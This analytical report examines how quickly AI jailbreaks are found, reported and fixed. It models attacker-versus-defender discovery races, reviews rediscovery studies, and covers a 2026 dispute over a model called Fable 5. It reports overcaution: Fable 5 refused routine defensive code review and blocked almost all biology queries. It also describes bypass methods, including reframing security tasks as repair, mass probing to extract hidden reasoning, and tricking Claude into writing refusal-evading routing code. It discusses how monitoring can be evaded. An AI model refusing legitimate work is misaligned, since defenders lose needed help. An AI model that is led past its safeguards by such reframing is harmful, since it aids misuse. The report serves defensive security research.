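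At any moment, the chance that somebody finds the flaw is proportional to a + d, and the attackers' part of that chance is a. Whenever the first discovery comes, the probability that attackers made it is therefore:

a / (a + d)

If attackers are first, an attacker-only window opens, during which they know about the flaw and defenders don't. Defenders are still searching at rate d, and having failed so far makes them neither faster nor slower, so they need another 1/d years on average. If defenders are first, there is no window. The average window across all flaws is the chance that attackers are first multiplied by the wait that follows:

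a / (a + d) × 1/d = a / (d(a + d))

### Three cases

These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI models.

| Case | Defenders' rate (d) | Attackers' rate (a) | Attackers are first | Average attacker-only window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 0.67 years |
| Enforcement mostly slows defenders | 0.25 | 0.2 | 44% | 1.78 years |
| Enforcement mostly slows attackers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5 years |

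When enforcement halves the rate at which defenders find flaws but slows attackers by only a fifth, attackers find more of the flaws first and the average window more than doubles. When enforcement slows attackers by 60% and defenders by 20%, it helps. Attackers then find fewer flaws first, although those flaws stay hidden longer than they would without enforcement (2.5 years instead of 2).

The attackers' share depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so enforcement raises that share only if it slows defenders proportionally more than attackers. Slowing both by half leaves the share at 33%.

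The window attackers have before defenders catch up is harder to shorten. Slowing both groups by half doubles the average window from 0.67 to 1.33 years, because defenders take twice as long to catch up. If enforcement slows defenders by 20%, it has to slow attackers by about 42% to keep the average at 0.67 years. Enforcement can therefore deter attackers more than defenders and still leave attackers with a longer average window.

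On the other hand, d includes the developer's staff and invited testers, so deterring outside researchers may not reduce it much. If outsiders account for a fifth of the defenders' rate and enforcement deters half of them, d falls by only 10%. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the value of a report depends partly on how likely attackers were to exploit the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it. Banning a researcher does the most damage when nobody else is testing for the same flaws.

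### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that both groups look for the same flaws, but defenders may barely look for some flaws, and their average rate won't show this. Suppose defenders find half of all flaws at a rate of 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, perhaps because few of them dare to test requests about weapons. Their average rate is still 0.5, but if attackers find both kinds at a rate of 0.25, the average window is 3.7 years instead of 0.67, and almost all of it comes from the neglected half. Enforcement that pushes researchers from one kind of flaw to another could therefore do more harm than enforcement that slows all their work a little.

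The formulas also assume that neither group learns from the other. In practice, a developer can discover a jailbreak by watching attackers use it. If that takes a month on average, the window without enforcement shrinks from eight months to about ten days. Even when enforcement mostly slows defenders, the window is only about 13 days. Attackers also learn from defenders, as the forum members who share research papers do. The formulas leave out any harm that results from this, because defenders already know about the flaw by then.

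Real search rates aren't constant either. Before a launch, invited testers can look for flaws while most attackers have no access to the model. If the testers find half of the flaws, the attackers' share of all flaws falls from 33% to 17%. After launch, a newly published technique may lead both groups to look in the same place at once, and a delay of a few weeks could then determine who finds a flaw first.

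A short model life changes the comparison. If the developer retires the model after a year and its flaws disappear with it, the average windows in the three cases are about 30, 29 and 14 days. Enforcement that mostly slows defenders then does no more harm than having no enforcement, because defenders' delays have little time to build up and slower attackers find fewer flaws before the model is retired. This doesn't hold if the next model has the same weakness, since the window then stays open.

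The last assumption is that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. This is often untrue of jailbreaks. The assumption also matters in an old argument about whether looking for flaws is worthwhile.

### What if attackers would never have found the flaw?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla questioned the value of finding and publishing ordinary software flaws. When a software company releases a fix, attackers learn that the flaw exists, and many users take months to install the fix. Publishing a flaw therefore causes some attacks, whereas keeping it secret leads to attacks only if an attacker finds the same flaw independently.

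Rescorla compared the two choices with a simple formula. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after a flaw becomes public, C_priv the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about it, and p the chance that attackers would find it by themselves. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks cost $1 million and private ones $250,000, p must be above 80%. Rescorla expected private attacks to cost less because few people take part and a careful victim would soon notice them.

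To estimate p, Rescorla studied 1,391 flaws from ICAT, an American government index, and checked whether discoveries slowed down as software aged. If they did, people were using up a limited supply of flaws, and two people would often find the same one. If discoveries continued at the same pace, the supply was probably so large that rediscovery would be rare.

Rescorla found no clear slowdown in the discovery of flaws in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. Combining all the data exaggerated any slowdown but still gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years. At that pace, the chance that someone finds a given flaw in a given year is a little under one in four, close to the race's result for attackers at a rate of 0.25. Rescorla considered this an upper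 limit and could not rule out that the true figure was close to zero.

This was an inference from the pace of discovery, not a count of rediscoveries. On a cryptography mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that when one person finds a bug, others are likely to find it too. Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied the question enough, and the next day he asked why obvious errors last so long in popular programs if auditors keep finding the same ones. One possible answer is that few people check the code that contains those errors.

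### Counting flaws that people found twice

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment answered Rescorla by counting the flaws in Microsoft's 2002–2004 security bulletins that more than one person had found independently. The bulletins sometimes credited several people with reporting a flaw, so Ozment checked the finders' own reports or emailed them to rule out people who had worked together. Of the 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders.

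This was probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited every finder. People also have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count covers only the time Microsoft spent preparing each fix, which ranged from 43 to 758 days for these 14 flaws.

Ozment also suggested why different people find the same flaws. They use the same tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When someone discovers a new type of flaw, others immediately look for more examples of it. A new product has obvious flaws that many of its first users will notice.

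Ozment also repeated the test for a slowdown, using flaws dated more carefully from one version of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. Two of the 17 models Ozment tried fitted the 39 flaws well, and both implied that the supply of undiscovered flaws was running down. Ozment and a colleague then analysed more data and found a slower decline that began later. Discoveries can therefore use up the flaws in a carefully maintained program, but these results are weak evidence about software in general.

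Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) did a much larger count in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 records of mostly high-severity flaws in four programs and looked for flaws that different people or organisations had reported separately. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had more than one finder.

| Program | Period | Flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
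| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These figures are revised. The first version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted repeated reports from Google's automated testing as rediscoveries.

The OpenSSL rate is almost certainly too low. OpenSSL's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went unnoticed for about two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. The sample has only 57 flaws, so a few missing records make a large difference.

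In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly because later rediscoveries are harder to observe, since a fix may already be public. But it also suggests that discoveries cluster, as Heartbleed's did, instead of arriving at a constant rate. If jailbreaks behave the same way, a researcher who waits three months for permission to test may lose what would otherwise have been a close race to find a flaw.

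### Flaws that someone kept secret

Ozment, like Herr and colleagues, studied reported flaws, but attackers would keep theirs secret. The best evidence on secret flaws comes from RAND, an American research institute. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group whose customers included governments. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, looking for signs that somebody else had found it and made it public.

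In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's stock of secret flaws. The median over 90 days was 0.87%, and the share over the full 14 years was about 40%. Exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

The 5.76% figure may understate how often flaws were rediscovered. Ablon and Bogart calculated life expectancy by assuming a constant rate of discovery, at which an average life of 6.9 years means that outsiders find about 13% of flaws each year. Some of the difference may arise because 5.76% is a median, so years in which many flaws were discovered have little effect on it. The two calculations also used different subsets of the data, because only 127 exploits had complete dates.

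Even so, this group's flaws seem to have been harder to find than those in the browser records. Herr and colleagues found rediscovery rates of 9.5% in Chrome and 20.2% in Android after three months, compared with under 1% in RAND's data. Some reasons for the gap are:

- The private group chose flaws that it could turn into working exploits, while the browser records include many that nobody could easily exploit.
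- Automated tools found many of the browser flaws, and other people could run similar tools.
- RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, while Herr and colleagues also counted private reports to the software's developer.

A flaw's severity may also affect how likely it is to be found by more than one person. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, in which 16.9% of the most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next most severe category. If the same is true of AI models, researchers and attackers are less likely to find the same serious jailbreaks than the same minor ones.

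None of these studies observed attackers secretly finding flaws that defenders already know, or the reverse, which is what matters most for selective deterrence. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* criticizes the RAND study for this, noting that critics of government secrecy worry about foreign spies finding the same flaws, not about flaws becoming public. All the data also predate the language models that now help attackers and defenders search for flaws.

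The result depends heavily on which estimate is used for the attackers' rate. RAND's yearly median gives a rate of about 0.06. With defenders at 0.5, attackers would then be first 11% of the time, and the average window would be two and a half months. Using the Android figure as if it were a yearly rate gives 0.25, which raises the attackers' share to 33% and the average window to eight months.

### Did Ozment refute Rescorla?

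Ozment showed that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but this doesn't prove that disclosure does more good than harm. If the chance of rediscovery is 7.7%, Rescorla's formula favours disclosure only when private attacks do at least 12 times as much damage as public ones. Even at RAND's figure of 40% over 14 years, private attacks would have to do one and a half times as much damage. Ozment himself concluded only that looking for flaws may benefit society.

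A better reply is that attackers may already know about the flaw. Rescorla assumed that the finder was first, and accepted that disclosure has an immediate benefit if attackers are already using the flaw. In the race without enforcement, attackers already know a third of the flaws that defenders find. Even at the lower rate based on RAND's data, the share is about one in nine. Someone who keeps quiet about a flaw that attackers already know lets the attacks continue.

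### Does Rescorla's objection apply to jailbreaks?

Rescorla's objection is much weaker for a jailbreak that a researcher reports privately. The objection assumes that users are slow to install fixes and that attackers learn from those fixes. When a developer changes a model on its own servers, every user gets the change immediately, and attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer. Rescorla acknowledges in a footnote that finding flaws might be worthwhile if companies could fix them without disclosing them.

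In the earlier example, cutting the cost of public attacks from $1 million to $50,000 would lower the required chance of rediscovery from 80% to 17%. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has dealt with it is riskier, because attackers can read the paper. Open-weight models also have the original problem, since the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" when it will stay in a product forever because the company no longer maintains the code, and a jailbreak for a downloaded model is immortal in much the same way.

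Rescorla's doubt about the size of the supply is harder to answer. If a model has thousands of jailbreaks and the developer blocks one, an attacker can use another. In the 2023 study of public jailbreaks, rewording a tenth of a blocked prompt was often enough to make it work again. If every rewording counts as a new flaw, the supply is practically endless and two people will almost never find the same one. Rediscovery should be much more common if all the rewordings count as one technique, because there are then far fewer flaws to find.

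Counting techniques is more useful, because a developer who understands one can train a classifier to catch many of its variations. It also fits Rescorla's argument, which covered only routine new examples of known types of flaw. Rescorla thought research into new types might well be worthwhile. By that standard, defenders lose much more when deterrence stops someone from finding a new universal jailbreak than when it stops someone from submitting another rewording of an old prompt.

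Learning of a flaw early is still valuable if the developer can only partly fix it, but less so than if they could remove it completely. If a new classifier blocks nine attempts in ten, attackers may still get an answer by trying repeatedly, so the harm can continue after the attacker-only window has closed. But each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attackers.

Sharing findings matters more for defenders when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose attackers know a jailbreak that works on three developers' models, and each developer's defenders would find it at a rate of 0.5 per year. If the developers share nothing, it takes 3.7 years on average before all three know about it. If the first to find it tells the other two immediately, it takes eight months on average.

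## How long does a flaw take to reach the developers who can fix it?

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak can't fix it. The developer has to hear about it, take it seriously and change something, and attackers can keep using the flaw until then. This delay was missing from the race between attackers and defenders, where defenders caught up as soon as any of them found the flaw.

### Five dates in a flaw's life

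To measure these delays, one would need to know five dates:

- **First private knowledge:** someone finds the flaw.
- **First use:** someone uses it to get harmful help.
- **Report:** someone tells the developer.
- **Mitigation:** the developer makes the flaw harder to use.
- **Publication:** anyone can read about it.

A careful researcher reports a flaw to the developer before publishing it, but some flaws become public first. A hobbyist may post a jailbreak on Reddit an hour after finding it, and the developer's staff may read about it there without ever getting a report.

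There is usually a record of when a flaw was reported, mitigated or published, but rarely of when an attacker first found or used it. The attacker-only window begins when an attacker finds the flaw, and attackers have no reason to announce that. The first use of a jailbreak on a hosted model reaches the developer's servers, but the staff may not recognise it. Once they understand the technique, they can search for it only in the old conversations they have kept. If a developer kept data for 30 days, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, a search on 1 August would find nothing from June. Attackers who practise on a downloaded model leave the developer no record.

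The date of a report doesn't show whether attackers found the flaw first. If a researcher reports a jailbreak a year after a model's release, attackers may have used it for months, or nobody may have tried that kind of request before. If attackers find the flaw at the race's invented rate of 0.25 a year, there is only a 22% chance that they would have found it by then. Even when a report comes early, an attacker may have found the flaw the day before.

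Some jailbreaks are older than the model they work on. 0DIN, an AI bug bounty platform started by Mozilla, recommends testing new models against catalogues of known attacks. It counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count fell to 11 partly because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. If those 11 came from such a catalogue, anyone who knew them from older models could have used them on the day Fable 5 came out. 0DIN was promoting its own scanner, but it also reported that Anthropic's models were getting harder to jailbreak.

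### What the available dates measure

One of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 had been online for over 240 days and still worked on the model versions they tested. That count starts when the prompt was published. OpenAI's staff could have read it that day, so the 240 days can't be counted as time when only attackers knew about it. More recently, forum users have complained that jailbreaks last only days or a week. That complaint is also about how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks that many people are already using.

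Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws included a commitment on response time, compared with 31% of the others. Some policies gave a fixed limit, such as 90 days, while others promised only a reply as soon as possible. A reply after 90 days would be of little use for a jailbreak that attackers replace every week. Piao and colleagues did not measure how quickly companies replied.

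Developers don't always fix a flaw quickly, even when it is reported early. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Nicholas Boucher and colleagues warned companies that a single invisible change to a text could mislead their language systems. The companies barely responded, and most didn't fix the problem at the time.

### Did companies' policies come late?

Piao and colleagues also compared the dates when companies' policies first addressed AI flaws with the dates of public incidents and academic papers. The comparison covered about 320 incidents and either 260 or 359 papers (their article gives both figures). They concluded that companies clarified their policies after academics had studied the flaws and after real incidents had occurred.

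The lag was longest for model extraction. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The lag was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people discussed widely after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70% of the AI mentions in company policies, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers.

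Piao and colleagues write that Asana, which makes work-management software, was accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, giving the month as March in one passage and June in another. The year looks wrong, because Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Asana probably added the mention of prompt injection to an older page. Asana was their main example of a company acting early, so correcting the date would make the industry look slower.

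The comparison also doesn't measure how long companies took to learn about flaws. Tripadvisor's policy was the earliest to mention AI, in December 2018, but it did so to exclude the company's AI product from its bounty. The AI coding company Cursor, whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws, has still fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Piao and colleagues warn that the lag isn't necessarily an oversight, because companies may have accepted AI reports under general rules or found the flaws themselves.

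The dates do show how long researchers had to guess whether a company wanted their reports. In 2021, someone who had found a way to copy a model could not have learnt this from any policy in the sample. A cautious researcher already worried about the terms of service might well keep quiet.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

The dispute over Fable 5 is unusually well dated, because the company, the government and the press all described it as it happened.

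| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 10 June | A user of a dark-web forum claims to have got past Fable 5's instructions |
| About 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic that its researchers have bypassed a Fable 5 safeguard |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary |
| 12 June | The government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
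| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions, and Anthropic announces a fix |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The forum claim comes from *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox. A Russian-speaking user claimed to have extracted and bypassed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. ZeroFox doesn't say that it tested the claim. Even if the user did extract the prompt, Anthropic doesn't regard revealing its system prompts as a cybersecurity risk and publishes them itself.

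Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed more publicly to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release, according to SecurityWeek. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that the company denied the demonstration had bypassed the safety classifiers. CyberScoop reported that outside researchers had found no way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The 11 jailbreaks 0DIN counted don't necessarily contradict this, because they may have concerned other subjects.

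Amazon's report had the most effect. Katie Moussouris, who created early bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, read it at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair. They then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

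Moussouris considered this to be normal defensive work and argued that trying to block it would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) agreed that the work was routine. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its older and smaller Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging, the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted.

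Anthropic announced this fix about 19 days after Amazon's report. The public could use the unfixed model for little more than three days, from its release until the night of 12 June. But few flaws are fixed on this timetable. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could call the Treasury secretary. Since Anthropic thought the behaviour was harmless, it might never have built the classifier if the government hadn't intervened.

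### Did a jailbreak cause the government's order?

Amazon's report probably triggered the order, though Anthropic's statements don't quite establish this. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the reason for the order to be a jailbreak, for which the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June, Anthropic identified Amazon's report and stated that the order "came after" the government learnt of it, which is weaker than saying the report caused the order.

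Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when the restrictions ended that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Neither remark explains the original decision.

The press accounts are more specific but rely heavily on unnamed sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic on 12 June to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's side recalled a 90-minute deadline with no explanation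 of the threat. The two sides disagree about how reasonable the government was, but both accounts are consistent with a sudden reaction to Amazon's report.

Axios lists Chinese access to Mythos as another government concern, alongside Amazon's call. Herrera and Nolan cite *The Washington Post*'s report that Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

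These worries help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and which only trusted partners could use. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from those partners. So the jailbreak report probably determined when the government acted, while earlier distrust made the order so broad.

0DIN instead blames Pliny's public claim for the order. Anthropic and the reporters who spoke to people involved all point to Amazon, and their accounts are more convincing.

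Fifty-four security specialists also protested the order, asking the government to lift the restrictions and assess AI risks through an open, scientific process (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). Some companies may become less willing to document jailbreaks if a narrow one can take a product off the market for over two weeks.

### Where reports get lost

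Most people who find a flaw have to report it through a form or an email address. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed, including at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of flaw, so a researcher can easily choose the wrong one. The problem is worse when a product runs on another company's model. Piao and colleagues point out that the researcher may not know which model the product uses, and that its maker can't fix that model.

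Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the AI Incident Database. So someone who has jailbroken a model without permission may have to identify themselves to the company that can ban them. A new email address might protect them, but the developer could still match the reported prompts to an account.

A report can also arrive without the details needed to fix the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version of the model and whether the finder reached it through a website, another product or their own software. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will, although the people who handle reports consider this critical to deciding what to fix first.

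Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to report it to each one. Telling Anthropic, Google and OpenAI means completing three forms with at least 17 required fields in total. Someone who has spent weeks on a jailbreak can manage the forms, but they also have to work out each company's rules about which flaws count. If they stop after the first form, the other two companies may not hear about the flaw until someone exploits it in their models.

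### One report for several developers

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to connect existing reporting systems rather than replace them, so a finder can fill in one form for several recipients. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports about abuse material stop there, and the form directs the finder to the proper authorities. For other flaws, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, though a full report can have up to 30.

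The software then produces a report that other computer systems can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected models. The finder can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy, so there should be no central store of unfixed jailbreaks for attackers to steal.

Sending a report to more people still makes a leak more likely. The design is meant to limit this risk by giving developers the full technical details and public databases only what is safe to publish. Easier reporting could also leave developers with many near-identical reports, since a slightly reworded jailbreak can look like a new one. Security researchers who tried early versions suggested grouping reports by meaning instead of exact wording.

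There is little evidence yet on whether people will use FLARE-AI. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations consulted have promised to connect their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues don't give figures for reports sent or flaws fixed, and they leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates to future research.

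FLARE-AI can shorten the time between when the first developer hears about a shared flaw and when the last one does. But it can't make a company accept jailbreak reports that its policy excludes. It also doesn't protect the finder from a ban, so someone who stays silent for fear of losing an account still has that reason not to report, even if the form is shorter.

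## What do developers learn from their own tests and from watching users?

A developer can sometimes learn of a flaw without anyone reporting it. When an attacker jailbreaks a hosted model, the prompt and the answer both pass through the developer's servers, so staff could in principle learn the jailbreak the first time anyone uses it. If they usually did, it would hardly matter whether bans kept researchers away, because attackers would reveal each jailbreak to the developer by using it. This may be the best argument against the selective deterrence hypothesis.

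### From a suspicious prompt to a new safeguard

Usually, a classifier or another automatic check first flags a suspicious request. A person then reads the request and the conversation around it. If it looks serious, investigators compare details such as payment information and network addresses to look for other accounts run by the same people. Engineers can then use the findings to train better classifiers or change the model.

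Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that went through all of these stages. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Staff investigated further because a military research institute would host the work. They found a platform that let dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve use AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised their location, and used the findings to improve its safeguards.

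Google and OpenAI work in a similar way. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disabled accounts behind several campaigns and fed what it had observed into its models' safety systems. According to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to distil its model (train another model on its answers).

Another distillation campaign is the clearest example of a developer watching attackers search for a flaw. An AI laboratory wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model produces before it answers and Anthropic tries to hide. Anthropic says the laboratory experimented with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger attack. Anthropic therefore had a record of the whole search, including the failures, which few outside researchers could have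 provided. But the larger attack still went ahead, so having the record did not ensure that Anthropic understood it in time.

### How quickly could monitoring expose a jailbreak?

Suppose a developer's checks recognise a particular jailbreak in one use out of fifty. (This figure is invented.) If q is the chance of recognising each use, the chance that nobody has noticed after n uses is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

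If a seller's customers use the jailbreak 500 times a day, the first flag comes after about two and a half hours on average, and the chance of a full day without a flag is 0.004%. If an attacker uses it three times a week, the first flag takes almost four months on average, and the chance of getting through the first month without one is 77%. This fits the complaint on criminal forums that shared jailbreaks soon stop working, and it suggests that private ones last much longer.

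In one case of the race between attackers and defenders, the developer took a month on average to notice a jailbreak. With one use in fifty recognised, that average would hold only if attackers used the jailbreak about 50 times a month.

The formula also assumes that every use has the same independent chance of being caught. But a jailbreak that gets past a classifier once may get past it every time. If the same classifier both blocks requests and alerts staff, a jailbreak that works also triggers no alert. The developer then has to rely on earlier failed attempts, checks that work differently, or outside tips. Skilled attackers leave fewer failed attempts, so their jailbreaks are the hardest to discover from those attempts.

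### What the staff can miss

Some misuse looks harmless even to someone reading it. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 fictitious people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who thought they were meeting real people and paid to keep chatting. The studio had found a way to misuse Claude without a jailbreak. Its instructions read like an ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

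The first clue can also come from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and doesn't say whether its own checks had flagged any of the accounts. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly draws on break-ins handled by Google's security firm Mandiant, as well as on activity in Gemini.

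Investigators may learn little from a flagged request if the developer hasn't kept the conversation. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts or the answers. The virologists' platform hid its users' requests by sending them through a service with this arrangement. Its own programmers were less careful and also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts. A classifier can still block a dangerous request that isn't stored, but investigators can't later check what else the person asked.

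Resold and stolen access make it harder to tell who is sending requests. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks, so their requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

Attackers can also switch to another model. The virologists' platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and the platform's programmers wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. (Claude wrote much of this code, because the programmers described the task as fixing unnecessary refusals.) A predictable safeguard can therefore leave its developer with less information, since attackers learn which requests not to send. If they switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, no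 developer sees their requests.

OpenAI saw part of one such switch. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

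OpenAI learnt this only because the user pasted secret work into a foreign company's chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar mistake by the people running another covert campaign, who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed their own security precautions. Developers can learn much less from people who avoid such mistakes.

### Could Anthropic tell whether the biology was dangerous?

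The chikungunya grant was one of five biology cases in the September report. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

The bird flu researcher whose account had an automatically generated name exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher planned to study mutations that adapt the virus to mammals, work that could help scientists recognise a coming pandemic but could also help someone cause one. Classifiers prevented the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for this work, and the company judges that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help.

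In the other three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. One of the resale account's customers used Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, an entire grant application on genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. The last two researchers were designing toxins that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic had built its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts working on new molecules.

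One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports. This looks suspicious, but a scientist might do it to protect unpublished work from rivals. Even an honest user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

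The strongest warning signs were who the users were and how they connected. But hiding one's location is weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems, because anyone in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These cases show that a developer can read a whole conversation and still not know whether it reveals a way to misuse the model. Good-faith researchers are also hard to recognize, because a question about viruses that tests the safeguards looks just like a real one.

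Anthropic has responded by restricting access more broadly. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked. It now argues that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Vetting could help establish users' intent, but it also makes the most sensitive safeguards harder for unapproved researchers to test.

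### What developers choose to publish

Developers decide which cases the public hears about. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found, so nobody can use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. The company also withheld the scientists' names, their countries and the substances involved. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* attributes this partly to Anthropic's uncertainty about what the scientists wanted. That uncertainty is a good reason not to accuse anyone, but withholding the details also prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's judgement.

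Even developers are unsure of some of their evidence. OpenAI estimates the scale of scams partly from what the scammers typed, and warns that it can't verify their claims. Commercial interests may also affect what developers publish. In its account of distillation, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories, some of which compete with it directly.

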